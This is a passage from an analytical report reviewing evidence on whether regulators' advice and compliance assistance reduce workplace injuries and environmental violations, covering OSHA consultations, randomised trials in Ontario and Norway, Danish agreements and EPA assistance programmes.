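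These studies also include consultations more limited than the visit described above. Foley notes that some involve no site visit and that others deal with one narrow issue. If telephone advice does less than a walk-through, the averages understate the effect of a full visit.

### How an ineffective consultation could appear to work

A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance but would not correct for the reasons firms ask for help. If 1,000 identical workshops each average two claims a year and claims occur at random, about 143 of them will have four or more in any one year, even though they are no more dangerous than the rest. Those 143 will average 4.5 claims that year, and the other 857 will average about 1.6.

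Suppose that a bad year makes owners more likely to call a consultant. Fourteen of the 143 unlucky workshops ask for a visit (about 10%), and so do 26 of the other 857 (about 3%). Together these 40 workshops had about 104 claims in the year of the visit. Suppose also that the consultant's advice has no effect on claims. The following year, the 40 workshops go back to averaging two claims each, or 80 in total. Their claims have fallen by 23%, while claims at the 960 workshops that had no visit have risen by about 1%.

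The whole difference comes from regression to the mean, and it is slightly larger than the difference in Washington's fixed-site industries. Adjusting for claims in earlier years, as the Washington researchers do, would not remove it, because the 40 workshops had an ordinary number of claims in those years. Their bad luck all fell in the year of the visit, which is the starting point for the comparison. Comparing the year after the visit with the two years before it would correctly show no change, because the average would be 80 claims in both periods.

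A selection effect can make the problem worse. Suppose that ten of the 40 owners called the consultant because they had just hired a safety manager, who would have cut their claims by 30% anyway. The expected number of claims in the second year drops from 80 to 74, and the consultation, which had no effect, now appears to have reduced claims by 29%.

Nobody knows how strong these effects are in Washington, but the inspection results give some indication. Claims at inspected fixed-site firms fell by 20.6 percentage points more than at firms with no visit, according to the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *DOSH Inspection Effectiveness* (2025). In the federal trial, inspections reduced serious injuries by an estimated 4% to 9%. Washington's inspectors may be better than OSHA's, and the two studies count different injuries. But if the true effect of a Washington inspection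 is near the top of the federal range, the state's estimate is more than twice the true effect.

Many Washington inspections follow a complaint or a serious injury, so they too tend to come after a bad year. But over five years, claims at fixed-site firms fell about as much after scheduled inspections (22.7%) as after other inspections (20.6%). A recent accident is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, although the state also uses claims records to decide which firms to schedule for inspection.

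If the bias is as large for consultations as for inspections, consultations might reduce claims at fixed-site firms by roughly 10%. The bias could easily be larger for consultations, because firms choose them but don't choose to be inspected. The same bias should make claims appear to fall after consultations in construction and trucking, so the rise in claims in those industries is harder to dismiss, even with so few firms.

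### Two older studies

Read's 2017 doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas used a far larger sample. According to Gray and Mendeloff, it followed 9,842 workplaces in 49 states over the seven years to September 2011. The rate of all recordable injuries at these workplaces fell by 35.8%, and the rate of injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a job transfer fell by 25.2%. Both rates fell more than in a nationally representative sample of workplaces.

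Read's result is unlikely to be due to chance, since the sample included almost 10,000 workplaces. But it contained only workplaces that had received consultations in more than one year. Employers who keep inviting a safety consultant back and promising to fix what the consultant finds are probably unusually committed to safety. Read used propensity scores, a statistical technique that makes two groups comparable on the characteristics in the data, but those characteristics don't normally include an owner's commitment to safety. The result is therefore better evidence about what committed firms achieve with a consultant's help than about what a visit would do for an average firm.

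Mendeloff and Gray evaluated the programme for OSHA in 2002, using data on manufacturers from the late 1990s. Injuries that caused lost workdays fell after consultations, but the researchers could not rule out that regression to the mean accounted for some or all of the fall.

### Deaths in construction

In a 2026 study, Gray and Mendeloff asked whether construction workers are less likely to die in states where consultants visit construction firms more often. Comparing states avoids the question of why a particular firm requested a visit. A firm can also leave a sprained wrist out of its records more easily than a death. Mendeloff and a colleague had earlier found that states with high death rates in construction tend to report low rates of non-fatal injury, apparently because firms that manage safety badly also keep bad records.

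The study covers all 50 states from 1992 to 2016. In its full form, the basic equation is

log(Y + 1) = a + b·VISIT + c·X + T + S + error

where Y is the number of construction deaths per 100,000 workers in a given state and year, and VISIT is the rate of consultation visits. X stands for a long list of other influences, including inspections, penalties, wages and union membership. It even includes smoking and seat-belt use, as signs of how people in the state feel about risk. T captures changes over time that affect every state, and S captures permanent differences between states. The researchers measured consultations and enforcement two years before the deaths, because a rise in deaths could itself prompt more requests for help.

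A negative b means that states with more consultations have fewer deaths. Gray and Mendeloff estimated b at −6.9 when they left out S, which corresponds to a death rate 8.2% lower at the average visit rate than with no consultations. The association was stronger in the 21 states that run their own enforcement, where b was −8.3. In the 29 states where federal OSHA handles enforcement, b was −3.7 and not statistically significant.

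With state fixed effects, S, added, the estimate depends on whether deaths in a state such as Vermont fall when that state increases its visits. Without S, it partly reflects differences between states such as Vermont and Texas, which differ in many ways besides their consultation programmes. In the states with their own enforcement, b shrank from −8.3 to −6.0 but remained significant. In the federal states, it barely changed, at −4.0, and remained insignificant. Permanent differences between states therefore explain some but not all of the original association.

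The contrast between the two groups may be due more to differences in the visits than to who enforces the rules. In states that run their own enforcement, 72% of construction consultations covered the whole site, while 69% of those in federal states were limited. When Gray and Mendeloff multiplied each state's visit rate by the share of full visits, or by the average number of serious hazards per visit, the coefficients for federal states were at least as large as those for the others. Visit rates also vary less among federal states, which makes any effect there harder to detect.

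This is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that thorough visits save more lives. The visit rate and the combined measures that multiply it are so closely correlated that the researchers could not include both in one equation. A combined measure could therefore look important only because it contains the visit rate. The figures on scope and hazards also come from 2016 to 2022, after nearly all the deaths in the analysis.

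States with their own enforcement have 43% of construction workers but account for 72% of construction consultations. Builders in states under federal enforcement request far fewer, even though penalties per inspection are almost three times as large there, which gives them more to gain from finding violations before an inspector does. Gray and Mendeloff suggest that states with their own enforcement spend more on their consultation programmes and can advertise them better. They also think that lower penalties may make firms less wary of the agency, but they did not test either explanation.

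Gray and Mendeloff calculate that, in states with their own enforcement, consultations at the 2016 level are associated with a 15% lower death rate, or about 39 fewer deaths a year in the 19 states with spending data. If these results are taken literally, the benefits are more than ten times what the public spends on the programmes, using the government's standard value for a life saved. The calculation leaves out what employers spend on fixing hazards and any non-fatal injuries that the visits prevent.

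A 15% reduction in deaths is surprisingly large for a programme that reaches so few sites. Gray and Mendeloff estimate that consultants visit 2% to 3% of American construction projects in a typical year. If projects are spread across the country as construction workers are, the share in states with their own enforcement is perhaps 5%. Even if consultants prevented every death at those projects, total deaths would fall by only about 5%, unless the projects were unusually dangerous. For deaths to fall by 15%, contractors would have to take what they learned from consultants and apply it at many other sites.

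Some of the benefits of a consultation may extend beyond the site visited. OSHA inspections reduce injuries at a company's other workplaces, and a roofing firm that buys harnesses after a consultation will presumably use them on its next job. But states could also expand their consultation programmes when builders, insurers and politicians are all taking safety more seriously, and fixed effects do not control for such changes. The same equations show no clear link between inspections and fewer deaths, which is odd because randomised evidence shows that inspections reduce injuries in other industries. Either inspections do little to prevent deaths in construction, or comparisons between states are a poor way to measure the effect of visits.

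The main limitation, which Gray and Mendeloff acknowledge, is that they had no names or addresses for the firms that consultants visited, so they could not check whether deaths occurred there.

### OSHA's estimate of injuries prevented

OSHA's summary of its 2023 working paper lists 8,791 "injuries prevented" each year and puts the on-site consultation programme's benefits at about $1.5 billion. The agency did not count these injuries or compare firms that had consultations with firms that did not.

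To estimate how many injuries its consultations prevent, OSHA began with the 1.17 million people who work at the sites its consultants visit each year. At the national average of three injuries per 100 workers, it would expect 35,162 injuries among them. It then assumed that a consultation prevents 25% of these, or 8,791. That percentage is the midpoint of the 15% to 35% reduction that an earlier OSHA review of research had attributed to safety programmes, in which a firm sets up a permanent system for finding and fixing hazards.

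A consultant may persuade an owner to set up such a programme, but many visits deal with a single machine or process. The 25% figure also applies to firms that carry out a full programme. OSHA recognises that these firms have willing managers, and argues that firms requesting consultations do too. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a short visit has the same effect as a permanent programme.

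OSHA also misunderstands regression to the mean. It uses the term to mean that injuries may rise again after a few years, and concludes that first-year results are good enough for an annual estimate. But in the example of the 1,000 workshops, the misleading fall in injuries happened in the first year.

The working paper tries two other methods. The first assumes that removing ten hazards prevents one injury, so it estimates that correcting the roughly 101,000 serious hazards consultants find each year prevents 10,107 injuries. The ratio comes from a programme in Maine in the early 1990s that made the 200 employers with the most injuries find and correct hazards. OSHA divided the number of hazards those employers had removed by the fall in lost-time injuries in Maine. OSHA acknowledges that changes to the state's compensation system and a weaker economy may have caused some of that fall, and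 that some employers counted every broken electrical outlet as a separate hazard.

The other method assumes that a consultation works as well as an inspection, which OSHA takes to reduce injuries by 10%. The resulting estimate is 3,516 injuries prevented and $592 million in benefits. OSHA thinks this is too low because, it says, consultants examine the whole workplace, find twice as many hazards as inspectors, and get more help from the employer. But consultants classify hazards as serious more readily than inspectors, because they don't have to collect evidence for a citation. And if about half of consultations have a limited scope, as Gray and Mendeloff report, many do not examine the whole workplace.

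OSHA said it borrowed results from other programmes because no empirical studies of its consultations existed. But the working paper lists the 2012 Washington study among its sources, and by 2023 Read had completed the dissertation and researchers had published a randomised trial of consultations in Ontario.

Replacing the assumed 25% with the 4% to 9% from the federal inspection trial would reduce the estimate to between about 1,400 and 3,200 injuries prevented a year. That would still make 20,000 visits worthwhile, but the new estimate also assumes that a consultant who cannot impose a fine is as effective as an inspector who can.

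## Trials that compare advice with inspection

Trials in Ontario and Norway compared advice with inspection by randomly assigning workplaces to one, the other or neither. Neither approach detectably reduced injuries or improved workers' health in either trial. In Norway, inspections improved compliance with the rules more than two years later, but advice had no significant effect on compliance.

### Manufacturers in Ontario

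From 2004 to 2008, Ontario ranked firms by the number and cost of their compensation claims over the previous three years. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of targeted OHS labour inspections* (2012), the province's Ministry of Labour aimed to inspect the worst 2% four times a year. It referred the next 8% to their industry's health and safety association, a publicly funded body separate from the ministry. The association could offer them advice or send them back to the ministry for less frequent inspections.

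In 2006, the associations for manufacturing and services realised that they could not approach every firm on their lists, so they worked with the institute's researchers to divide the firms at random. *A randomised controlled study to evaluate the effectiveness of targeted occupational health* (Hogg-Johnson, Robson and colleagues, 2012) reports the results for 2,153 manufacturers. The associations were to offer a consultation to 600 of them, and the ministry was to inspect 619. The other 934 were a comparison group and received the usual services. The workplaces were fairly dangerous, with 14.2 claims per 100 full-time workers in 2005.

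The associations contacted 83% of the firms assigned to consultation, and 63% engaged with them. Inspectors visited 75% of the firms assigned to inspection. Over the following 21 months, claims fell by about 10% to 12% in all three groups, and days lost to disability fell by similar amounts. The Institute for Work & Health found no difference between the groups among service firms either.

The advice in this trial was brief and came from industry associations instead of the regulator. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, gives the average length of a consultation as three hours, and one association described its approach as a "light touch". The associations approached the firms, whereas OSHA's consultants wait for firms to ask. Managers may have spoken more freely to an association than they would have to the ministry, or taken its advice less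 seriously. The trial cannot show which, because no group received advice from the ministry alone.

During the trial year, the ministry inspected 22% of the firms in both the comparison and consultation groups for reasons unrelated to the trial, such as a complaint. Assignment to inspection therefore raised a firm's chance of being inspected by only about 53 percentage points. If each inspection prevented 9% of a firm's claims, the upper estimate from the federal OSHA trial, claims in the inspection and comparison groups would have differed by less than 5%.

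Ontario firms were also used to inspectors, so an extra visit may have changed little. The ministry carried out 15 inspections a year for every 1,000 workers, 30 times the rate in California, where the Cal/OSHA study found that inspections reduced injuries.

Some of the chosen firms may not have been especially dangerous. Hogg-Johnson and colleagues report that inspectors wrote orders in 56% of cases, but according to the institute's account, which also covers service firms, 60% of inspected firms received none. The orders typically concerned how a firm organised safety, and few dealt with a specific hazard. A ministry official said the study confirmed that claims data alone were a poor basis for choosing firms.

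### Home-care services in Norway

Norwegian researchers tested advice and inspection in municipal home care, where nurses and assistants lift patients, often in awkward positions, and work under time pressure. These workers have high rates of back pain and mental distress.

The researchers drew 132 municipalities at random from 187 eligible ones and assigned them to inspection, a guidance workshop, an online risk-assessment tool or a control group. After 28 withdrew, the researchers dropped the online tool and randomly reassigned its municipalities to the other groups. Ninety-six took part, with 30 assigned to inspection, 31 to workshops and 35 to the control group.

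The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority delivered both the advice and the inspections between May and October 2019, so this trial comes closer than Ontario's to comparing two options open to one regulator. For each inspection, two inspectors gave three weeks' notice, then visited the service's office and worked through a checklist based on the law. They gave advice as well as orders, and did not enter patients' homes. Inspectors found breaches in 28 of the 29 municipalities they visited, with an average of seven in each.

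The workshops lasted half a day and brought together managers and employee representatives from five to seven services. Each service presented problems from its own workplace, and two inspectors suggested ways to deal with them.

In *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk* (Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues, 2022), participants rated the usefulness of inspections and workshops on a scale of 1 to 5. Inspections averaged 4.1 and workshops 3.9. But when the researchers asked managers whether they had made or planned any improvements, 97% said yes after an inspection, 78% after a workshop and 81% in the control group. A regulator relying on the ratings alone would have judged the workshops a success, even though managers in the control group reported improvements about as often.

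Finnanger Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of the Labour Inspectorate Authority's regulatory tools on psychosocial and biomechanical*, surveyed employees about 30 features of their work, from bullying to heavy lifting. Inspections had no favourable effect. After the workshops, employees reported more say in decisions, more control over the pace of work and managers who did more to encourage independence. None of these improvements remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

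That correction is important here because the researchers compared the workshop and control groups on 30 measures at two follow-up surveys, or 60 times in all. At the usual 5% threshold, they could expect about three significant differences by chance even if the workshops did nothing. Finnanger Garshol and colleagues point out that the three improvements are related, which might mean they are real. But answers to related questions tend to move together, so if chance raises one, it will often raise the others.

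Health did not improve detectably either. In *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority’s regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, Finnanger Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024) found no significant effect of inspections or workshops on nine self-reported measures, including pain and mental distress, after the same correction. They also followed the sick leave of 1,202 employees for 18 months through a national register and found no significant effect of either service.

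Inspections and workshops seemed to differ in their effect on compliance. Between 24 and 30 months after they took place, inspectors visited all three groups and counted breaches of the rules. Finnanger Garshol, Emberland and colleagues report in *The effect of the Labour Inspection Authority’s regulatory tools on compliance* that overall compliance was better in the inspection group than in the control group, and that the workshops had no significant effect. Inspected services had received a list of their own breaches and orders to correct them, while services that attended a workshop had received advice only on the problems they chose to present. The inspected services had also already been through an official check, so they had a better idea of what inspectors would look for.

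In this kind of work, compliance could plausibly improve without a detectable improvement in working conditions. A manager can satisfy a rule that requires a risk assessment by writing one, without adding a nurse to the evening shift. Finnanger Garshol and colleagues suggest that the rules on stress and workload may be too vague to produce much change, since job demands have no numerical limits like those for noise or chemicals.

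### Attrition and the pandemic

The Norwegian researchers invited 3,985 employees, of whom 1,669 answered the first questionnaire and only 577 were still answering a year after the visits and workshops. Dropout rates were similar in all three groups, between 64% and 67%, so attrition probably did not favour one group over another. But it made the estimates less precise and skewed the remaining sample towards older employees and those who worked more hours.

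The register avoided this problem because it recorded sick leave whether or not an employee kept answering questionnaires. But in the year before the trial, 27.6% of the control group had taken sick leave for a musculoskeletal or psychological condition, compared with 18.2% of the inspection group and 21.1% of the workshop group. The researchers adjusted for this imbalance, which may have arisen by chance or because more than a quarter of the municipalities dropped out after the draw.

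The pandemic reached Norway in early 2020, about five to ten months after the inspections and workshops. It affected all three groups, so it would not by itself favour one over another. But managers who had planned to share out the heavy lifting more fairly now had more urgent work. Several municipalities were also merging with their neighbours at the time. The trial may therefore underestimate what the workshops would achieve without these disruptions.

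### How to read a result of "no effect"

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that the advice had no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. The confidence interval helps distinguish the two because it gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The table shows the Norwegian results for sick leave due to musculoskeletal and psychological conditions, as differences from the control group with 95% confidence intervals.

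| | Inspection | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Days of sick leave | −11% (−50% to +59%) | −2% (−46% to +76%) |
| Number of absences | −7% (−28% to +21%) | +5% (−19% to +36%) |

The workshops might have reduced the number of absences by almost a fifth or increased it by more than a third. If they really reduced it by 10%, a worthwhile result for half a day's work, a trial with estimates this imprecise had only about a one-in-eight chance of finding a significant effect. To raise that chance to the customary 80%, the researchers would have needed about 12 times as many participants, or nearly 1,200 municipalities, but Norway had only 422. The sick-leave results therefore provide very little evidence about whether the workshops had a moderate effect.

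The result for mental distress is much more informative. On a scale from 1 to 4, the workshops' estimated effect after a year was −0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.07. A 10% improvement would have been a fall of about 0.14, which is outside that interval, so the workshops probably did not reduce distress by as much as 10%, at least among the employees who were still answering.

This result is surprising given how few people responded. Indregard, Knardahl and colleagues calculated in *Effectiveness of the Labour Inspection Authority's regulatory tools for work environment* that the trial needed 891 employees per group, but the last survey had between 172 and 220. They would have needed only 222 per group if they had assigned employees individually. They quadrupled that number because colleagues in one municipality share managers and working conditions and so might give similar answers,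 but colleagues' answers about mental distress turned out to be hardly more alike than those of strangers.

Ontario's trial is weak evidence that consultations are ineffective in general, because it didn't detect a benefit from inspections either. Randomised evidence from the United States indicates that inspections reduce injuries by a modest amount. If Ontario's inspections had a similar effect, the trial missed it and could also have missed a similar benefit from consultations. Otherwise, something about Ontario's firms or visits left little room for improvement, which would have limited the effect of advice too. The trial is better evidence that a three-hour visit which firms have not requested does not produce a large fall in injuries.

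The Norwegian compliance results are harder to dismiss because they showed an effect of inspection. But the researchers compared each service with the control group, and finding a significant effect for inspection but not for the workshops does not prove that the two effects differ. The workshops may have improved compliance by a smaller amount that the trial could not detect.

### Advice after an order in Denmark

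A regulator can also advise firms it has just inspected. Schubert and colleagues cite two studies in which firms were more likely to adopt safety measures if their managers had a consultation after the inspection.

Denmark's workplace safety agency, the Danish Working Environment Authority, designed a much larger trial called *"Dialogue and Guidance"*. According to the trial's registration, the agency planned to enrol 4,500 workplaces that had received an improvement notice, an official order to correct a violation. All of them would get the advice that inspectors normally give during a visit. After the deadline for appealing the notice, one group would also get a follow-up phone call and another a follow-up meeting in person. The trial excluded the most serious cases, such as firms where the inspector had prohibited work.

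The researchers planned to measure how much priority workplaces gave to safety after six months, and the notices they received at their next inspection, about 12 to 18 months later. The notices are the more useful measure because they depend on what inspectors find rather than on answers to questionnaires. The sample is large enough to detect a fairly small effect. If inspectors returned to every workplace and issued new notices to half of the comparison group, a trial with 1,500 workplaces in each group would probably detect a fall from 50% to 45% in the share receiving them. The registry entry lists the trial's status as unknown and shows no results.

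Every workplace in such a trial would have received an order, so the trial could show whether extra advice makes an order more effective, but not whether advice can replace it.

### Danish agreements in place of orders

Denmark has also tried replacing orders with written agreements, though without a randomised trial. Since 2020, an inspector who suspects a violation can offer the firm an agreement instead of investigating further. The firm promises to solve the problem by a deadline and can ask the inspector for help by telephone or during another visit. The inspector then returns to check the result.

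Ajslev, Kjærgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fra påbud til aftaleforløb* ("From orders to agreements"), evaluated the scheme with funding from the authority. They studied 20 firms in eight industries and interviewed 93 people, including managers, employees and inspectors. Every firm had taken at least one measure to solve the problem, and some as many as seven. Half had also applied what they learned to other problems or departments. Most were happy with the help, although some found it too vague to be of much use.

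The scheme covers hazards that orders often don't cover. Of the completed agreements, 40% concerned psychosocial problems, such as time pressure or threats of violence, and 31% concerned strain on muscles and joints. Danish inspectors issue relatively few orders on these subjects, partly because proving a violation takes a lot of work. An agreement requires only a suspicion, so the inspector can spend less time collecting evidence and more time helping.

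In interviews, managers said they signed the agreements because they wanted the authority's knowledge and support, and because they wanted to avoid an order. The agreements therefore combine advice with some deterrence, and Denmark might not get the same response if its inspectors had no power to issue orders.

The evaluation cannot show that agreements work better than orders, or that they reduce injuries or strain. It had no comparison group, and the firms that accept an agreement are likely to be the more willing ones. Inspectors found that firms had broken only about 3% of agreements, but some firms may have had little to fix, because the inspector had not established a violation beforehand. Ajslev and colleagues recommend comparing the measures that firms take under agreements with those they take after other responses from the authority.

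### Why the trials are less favourable than before-and-after studies

In Ontario, claims fell by 10% to 12% at firms that the trial assigned to no extra service. Without this comparison group, the same fall among firms assigned to consultation might have looked like an effect of the advice. Some of the decline was probably regression to the mean, since the province had chosen these firms for their bad records, and some may have been a general improvement in safety. The Washington studies also compare visited firms with others, but regression to the mean may still have inflated their results.

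Low take-up would also have diluted any benefit in Ontario. If a consultation reduced claims by 10% at the 63% of firms that engaged, average claims across the whole group would fall by only about 6%. Before-and-after studies leave out the firms that declined the consultation.

Another difference may lead the trials to understate the benefits of existing consultation programmes. An owner who has asked for a visit has probably set aside time for it and is ready to spend some money afterwards, whereas the Ontario associations approached firms that had shown no such interest. OSHA's consultants also require employers to correct serious hazards by a deadline, while the inspectors who led the Norwegian workshops never saw the workplaces they discussed.

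Ontario's result is more relevant than Norway's to a regulator considering sending advisers to firms that have not asked for them, and it is discouraging. A regulator deciding whether to keep a service for firms that do ask would need a trial among those firms, which neither Ontario nor Norway ran.

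## Compliance assistance in environmental regulation

Environmental agencies also advise the firms they regulate, but there is less evidence on whether their advice works. The most detailed study links visits from the EPA to fewer violations at sites that produce modest amounts of hazardous waste, but not at the largest producers. In December 2025, the EPA told its staff to put more weight on assistance. It is too early to tell whether this has changed how much firms pollute.

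### How environmental agencies deliver help

The EPA began offering formal compliance assistance after it created a single enforcement office in 1994. The economist Sarah Stafford describes what followed in *Do Carrots Work?* (2012). The agency opened four assistance centres, each aimed at small businesses in one industry. In 1999, it decided to focus more on writing guides and training materials for states, local governments and private organisations to pass on. Its ten regional offices still ran workshops and visited some sites themselves.

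Some firms needed help because they didn't know or understand the rules. Stafford cites Colorado officials who found sites repeatedly breaking the rules on storing hazardous waste because they didn't know the rules applied to them. In New Hampshire, fewer than half of the sites met the training requirements for hazardous waste, and officials blamed a common belief that OSHA's safety training counted. Brehm and Hamilton studied Minnesota firms that failed to report their toxic releases, and found that signs of ignorance explained the failures better than signs of deliberate evasion.

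The EPA's commitment to assistance has changed with the president. Its 2003 plan, under George W. Bush, listed assistance as the first way to increase compliance, ahead of enforcement. Barack Obama's proposed budget for 2012 eliminated separate funding for assistance and moved the money to monitoring and enforcement. Stafford found no sign that either administration had based its decision on an evaluation.

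### Stafford's study of hazardous waste

Stafford's working paper covers 348,838 sites in the continental United States that generate hazardous waste. About 10,000 were large generators, which produce more than 1,000 kilograms a month. About 172,000 were small generators, which produce between 100 and 1,000 kilograms, and about 167,000 were very small generators, which produce less than 100 kilograms.

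Because the EPA's data did not show which sites had received assistance, Stafford counted the assistance visits each EPA region made in 2006 and divided them by the number of facilities the agency regulated there. The rate ranged from six visits per 100,000 facilities around the Great Lakes to 1,466 in a region that includes Colorado and Utah, where the EPA had visited more than 1,500 car service centres. Stafford examined whether sites in regions with more visits had fewer violations in 2007.

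A regional rate avoids one selection effect because it doesn't compare firms that asked for help with firms that didn't. But officials only record violations at sites they inspect, which creates another. In 2007 they inspected 38% of large generators, 3.6% of small ones and 2% of very small ones. They also tend to choose sites they suspect of breaking the rules, so violations are probably more common at inspected sites than at the rest.

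To deal with this, Stafford estimated two equations together:

V* = β₁x₁ + ε₁

I* = β₂x₂ + ε₂

V* is a site's underlying tendency to break the rules, and I* is the regulator's tendency to inspect it. A site is in violation if V* is above zero, and officials inspect it if I* is above zero. The x terms contain the influences that Stafford could measure, such as assistance visits, past violations and the amount of waste, and the ε terms contain everything else. If inspectors act on suspicions that are not in the data, ε₁ and ε₂ will be positively correlated. The method estimates this correlation along with the effects of the measured influences by finding the values that best explain which sites officials inspected and what they found there.

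This works best if something affects a site's chance of inspection without affecting its compliance. Stafford used the change in each state's total inspections between 2006 and 2007. A state that does more inspections is more likely to reach any given site, but managers are unlikely to know that the total has risen. The assumption would fail if a state publicised a crackdown.

The table shows how the estimated chance of a violation changes at a representative site when assistance visits or state inspections increase by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. For all sites combined, one standard deviation is about two assistance visits per 1,000 regulated facilities, or 18 inspections per 1,000 facilities under the hazardous-waste rules.

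| Type of site | Estimated chance of a violation | More assistance visits | More inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8% | −0.7 points | −1.5 points |
| Large generators | 35% | +0.4 points | −2.9 points |
| Small generators | 19% | −1.7 points | −1.8 points |
| Very small generators | 8% | +2.0 points | −3.1 points |

The effect of assistance was statistically significant only for all sites together and for small generators, and only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. The effect of inspections was significant at the 5% level for all sites together and for very small generators. Stafford concludes that the two effects are roughly similar in size. Two other measures of assistance, the number of firms reached in any way and the number of guides and workshops produced, had no significant effect. Stafford considers these measures less reliable because the regions may have counted very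 different things.

Two visits seem to achieve about half as much as 18 inspections, but this doesn't show that assistance is a better use of resources, because the estimated effect is too large to come from the visits alone. Two extra visits per 1,000 facilities reach 0.2% of them. If the EPA spread its visits evenly across the facilities it regulates, they could directly reduce the share in violation by at most 0.2 points, even if every visited site had been breaking the rules and then stopped. The other 0.5 points would have to come from advice spreading between firms, other help in the same regions, or regional differences unrelated to assistance.

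Regional differences are a serious concern because there were only ten regions. Stafford controlled for influences such as the cost of pollution control and the income of environmental groups in each state, and the results held when she excluded visits to car service centres. But the sample of almost 350,000 sites makes the evidence on assistance look stronger than it is, because every site in a region has the same visit rate. Stafford's margins of error account for similarities between sites in the same state, but not between states in the same region, so the results may not be significant even at the 10% level.

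The study therefore provides some evidence that assistance helps smaller generators, but none that it helps large ones. This makes sense if large sites already employ people who know the rules. It also fits the EPA's practice of directing most of its assistance to small and medium-sized businesses.

### Assistance combined with penalties

If the cooperative theory is right, assistance should work better where the regulator also punishes violations. The EPA said in the 1990s that assistance could not succeed without a threat of formal enforcement. Stafford tested this prediction by checking whether the effect of assistance varied with the average penalty in each state.

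Stafford found little support for the idea that assistance and penalties consistently strengthen each other. For very small generators, assistance worked better where penalties were higher. For these sites, the two-point increase in violations in the table applies only where penalties are zero. At the average penalty, the same equation implies that assistance reduces violations. But for large generators and for all sites combined, assistance looked less effective where penalties were higher.

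Other researchers have compared "adversarial" and "cooperative" styles of environmental enforcement, but as Stafford points out, those studies do not examine particular tools. An inspector's cooperative manner could improve compliance even if the agency's workshops achieve nothing, or the reverse. Burby and Patterson's study of North Carolina's rules on sediment from building sites does separate two possible influences, deterrence and clearer rules. It found that both improved compliance, and that clearer rules helped especially when they set a result and let builders decide how to achieve it.

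Stafford also checked whether assistance displaced inspections. Sites in regions with more EPA visits were no less likely to face an inspection. In states with their own assistance programmes, very small generators were less likely to be inspected and small generators more likely, though both results were significant only at the 10% level. State programmes had no significant effect on violations, but Stafford recorded only whether a state had a programme, based on agency websites in 2010, so the measure does not distinguish a busy team of advisers from a single hotline.

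### The Massachusetts auto-body programme

In the late 1990s, the Massachusetts Office of Technical Assistance used money from the EPA to develop the Collision Repair Auto Shop Help (CRASH) Course, which advised car repair shops. The office existed to help firms prevent pollution and had no enforcement powers. Rick Reibstein, who came up with the programme's approach, describes it in *Good Faith as a Fundamental Principle for Relational Environmental Governance*.

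The office worked with the trade association and several shop owners to condense the many rules that might apply to a body shop into one guide. The guide also recommended some practices that the law did not require, such as measuring out spray paint precisely, which reduces waste and saves the shop money.

The office couldn't promise lower fines, but the enforcement agencies could, and their penalty policies already took a firm's "good faith" into account. The heads of the agencies signed a joint letter saying that a shop could use the guide's checklist to show an inspector that it had tried to comply. At workshops across the state in 1998 and 1999, officials who might fine the owners told them the same thing. One official said that if he found a shop discharging oily washwater and making no effort to control it, he might seek several thousand dollars for each day of violation. He said that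 if the shop was following the guide, he would not seek the maximum and might seek nothing.

Reibstein's main evidence for the programme's effect is a survey with nearly 100 responses. It found that shops paid more attention to matters such as protective equipment, hazardous waste and record-keeping after receiving the materials. But owners who had used the guide may have been more likely to reply, and a shop can pay more attention to its waste without handling it legally. Comparing inspection results or measured emissions at these shops with those at shops that had not yet received the guide would have been much more informative.

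The offer of leniency may also have been worth less than it sounded. Reibstein says the industry had never received much enforcement attention. If a shop has a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine each year, even a guarantee of no fine is worth only $100 a year. For many shops, the simpler rules and the savings on paint may have been better reasons to follow the guide.

### The EPA's "compliance first" policy

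On 5 December 2025, the EPA's acting head of enforcement, Craig Pritzlaff (2025), sent staff a memo titled *Reinforcing a "Compliance First" Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*. It applies to civil cases, including ongoing ones. When staff find a possible violation, they must first ask how the firm can comply as quickly and efficiently as possible.

Staff must prioritize outreach, technical assistance and training, and encourage firms to audit themselves and report what they find. They should tell a firm what to expect at each stage of an inspection or case, so that it can fix problems early. They can use formal enforcement if assistance or informal action doesn't work or isn't suitable. They can also start with formal enforcement in an emergency that threatens serious harm, or when a firm refuses to let inspectors in or knowingly and repeatedly breaks the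 rules.

So far, this resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but Pritzlaff also made enforcement harder to use. Staff must now base any finding of violation on the "best reading" of the law, and if a firm raises a concern about how the EPA has applied a rule, they must refer the question upwards for a national decision. They also need approval from the head of enforcement before negotiating for remedies such as independent audits. Until further guidance, settlements cannot include extra environmental projects, which previous administrations had used to benefit communities affected by pollution.

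Thirteen state attorneys general asked the EPA to withdraw the memo in March 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Calls on EPA to Resume Enforcement Activity* (2026), they warned that it would delay action against polluters and increase pollution. The EPA (2026) replied in July that only serious legal disputes went to headquarters, that this kept decisions consistent nationwide, and that it still encouraged voluntary audits and self-reporting. But it confirmed it was reviewing the use of broader remedies, such as independent audits and extra environmental projects.

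Cynthia Giles, who led EPA enforcement under Obama, objects to the emphasis on assistance itself. In Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* (2026), she says that refineries, chemical plants and other large facilities already know how to comply, and that enforcement motivates them to do so. Stafford found no benefit from assistance at large generators, which is consistent with Giles's view. The case for the policy is therefore stronger for small workshops than for refineries.

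### Two sets of enforcement figures

The EPA and its critics have published enforcement figures that seem to conflict. The EPA (2026) announced some of its strongest enforcement results in years. In *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term*, the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an environmental group, described a "dramatic collapse". The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative (EDGI), a research network, reached a similar conclusion in *EPA's Enforcement Performance Under Trump Takes Historic Dive* (2026).

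| Measure | Source | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil cases concluded | EPA | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2,127, the most in nine years |
| All inspections | Bloomberg Government, from EPA data | October 2024 to September 2025 | About 8,300, the second most in eight years |
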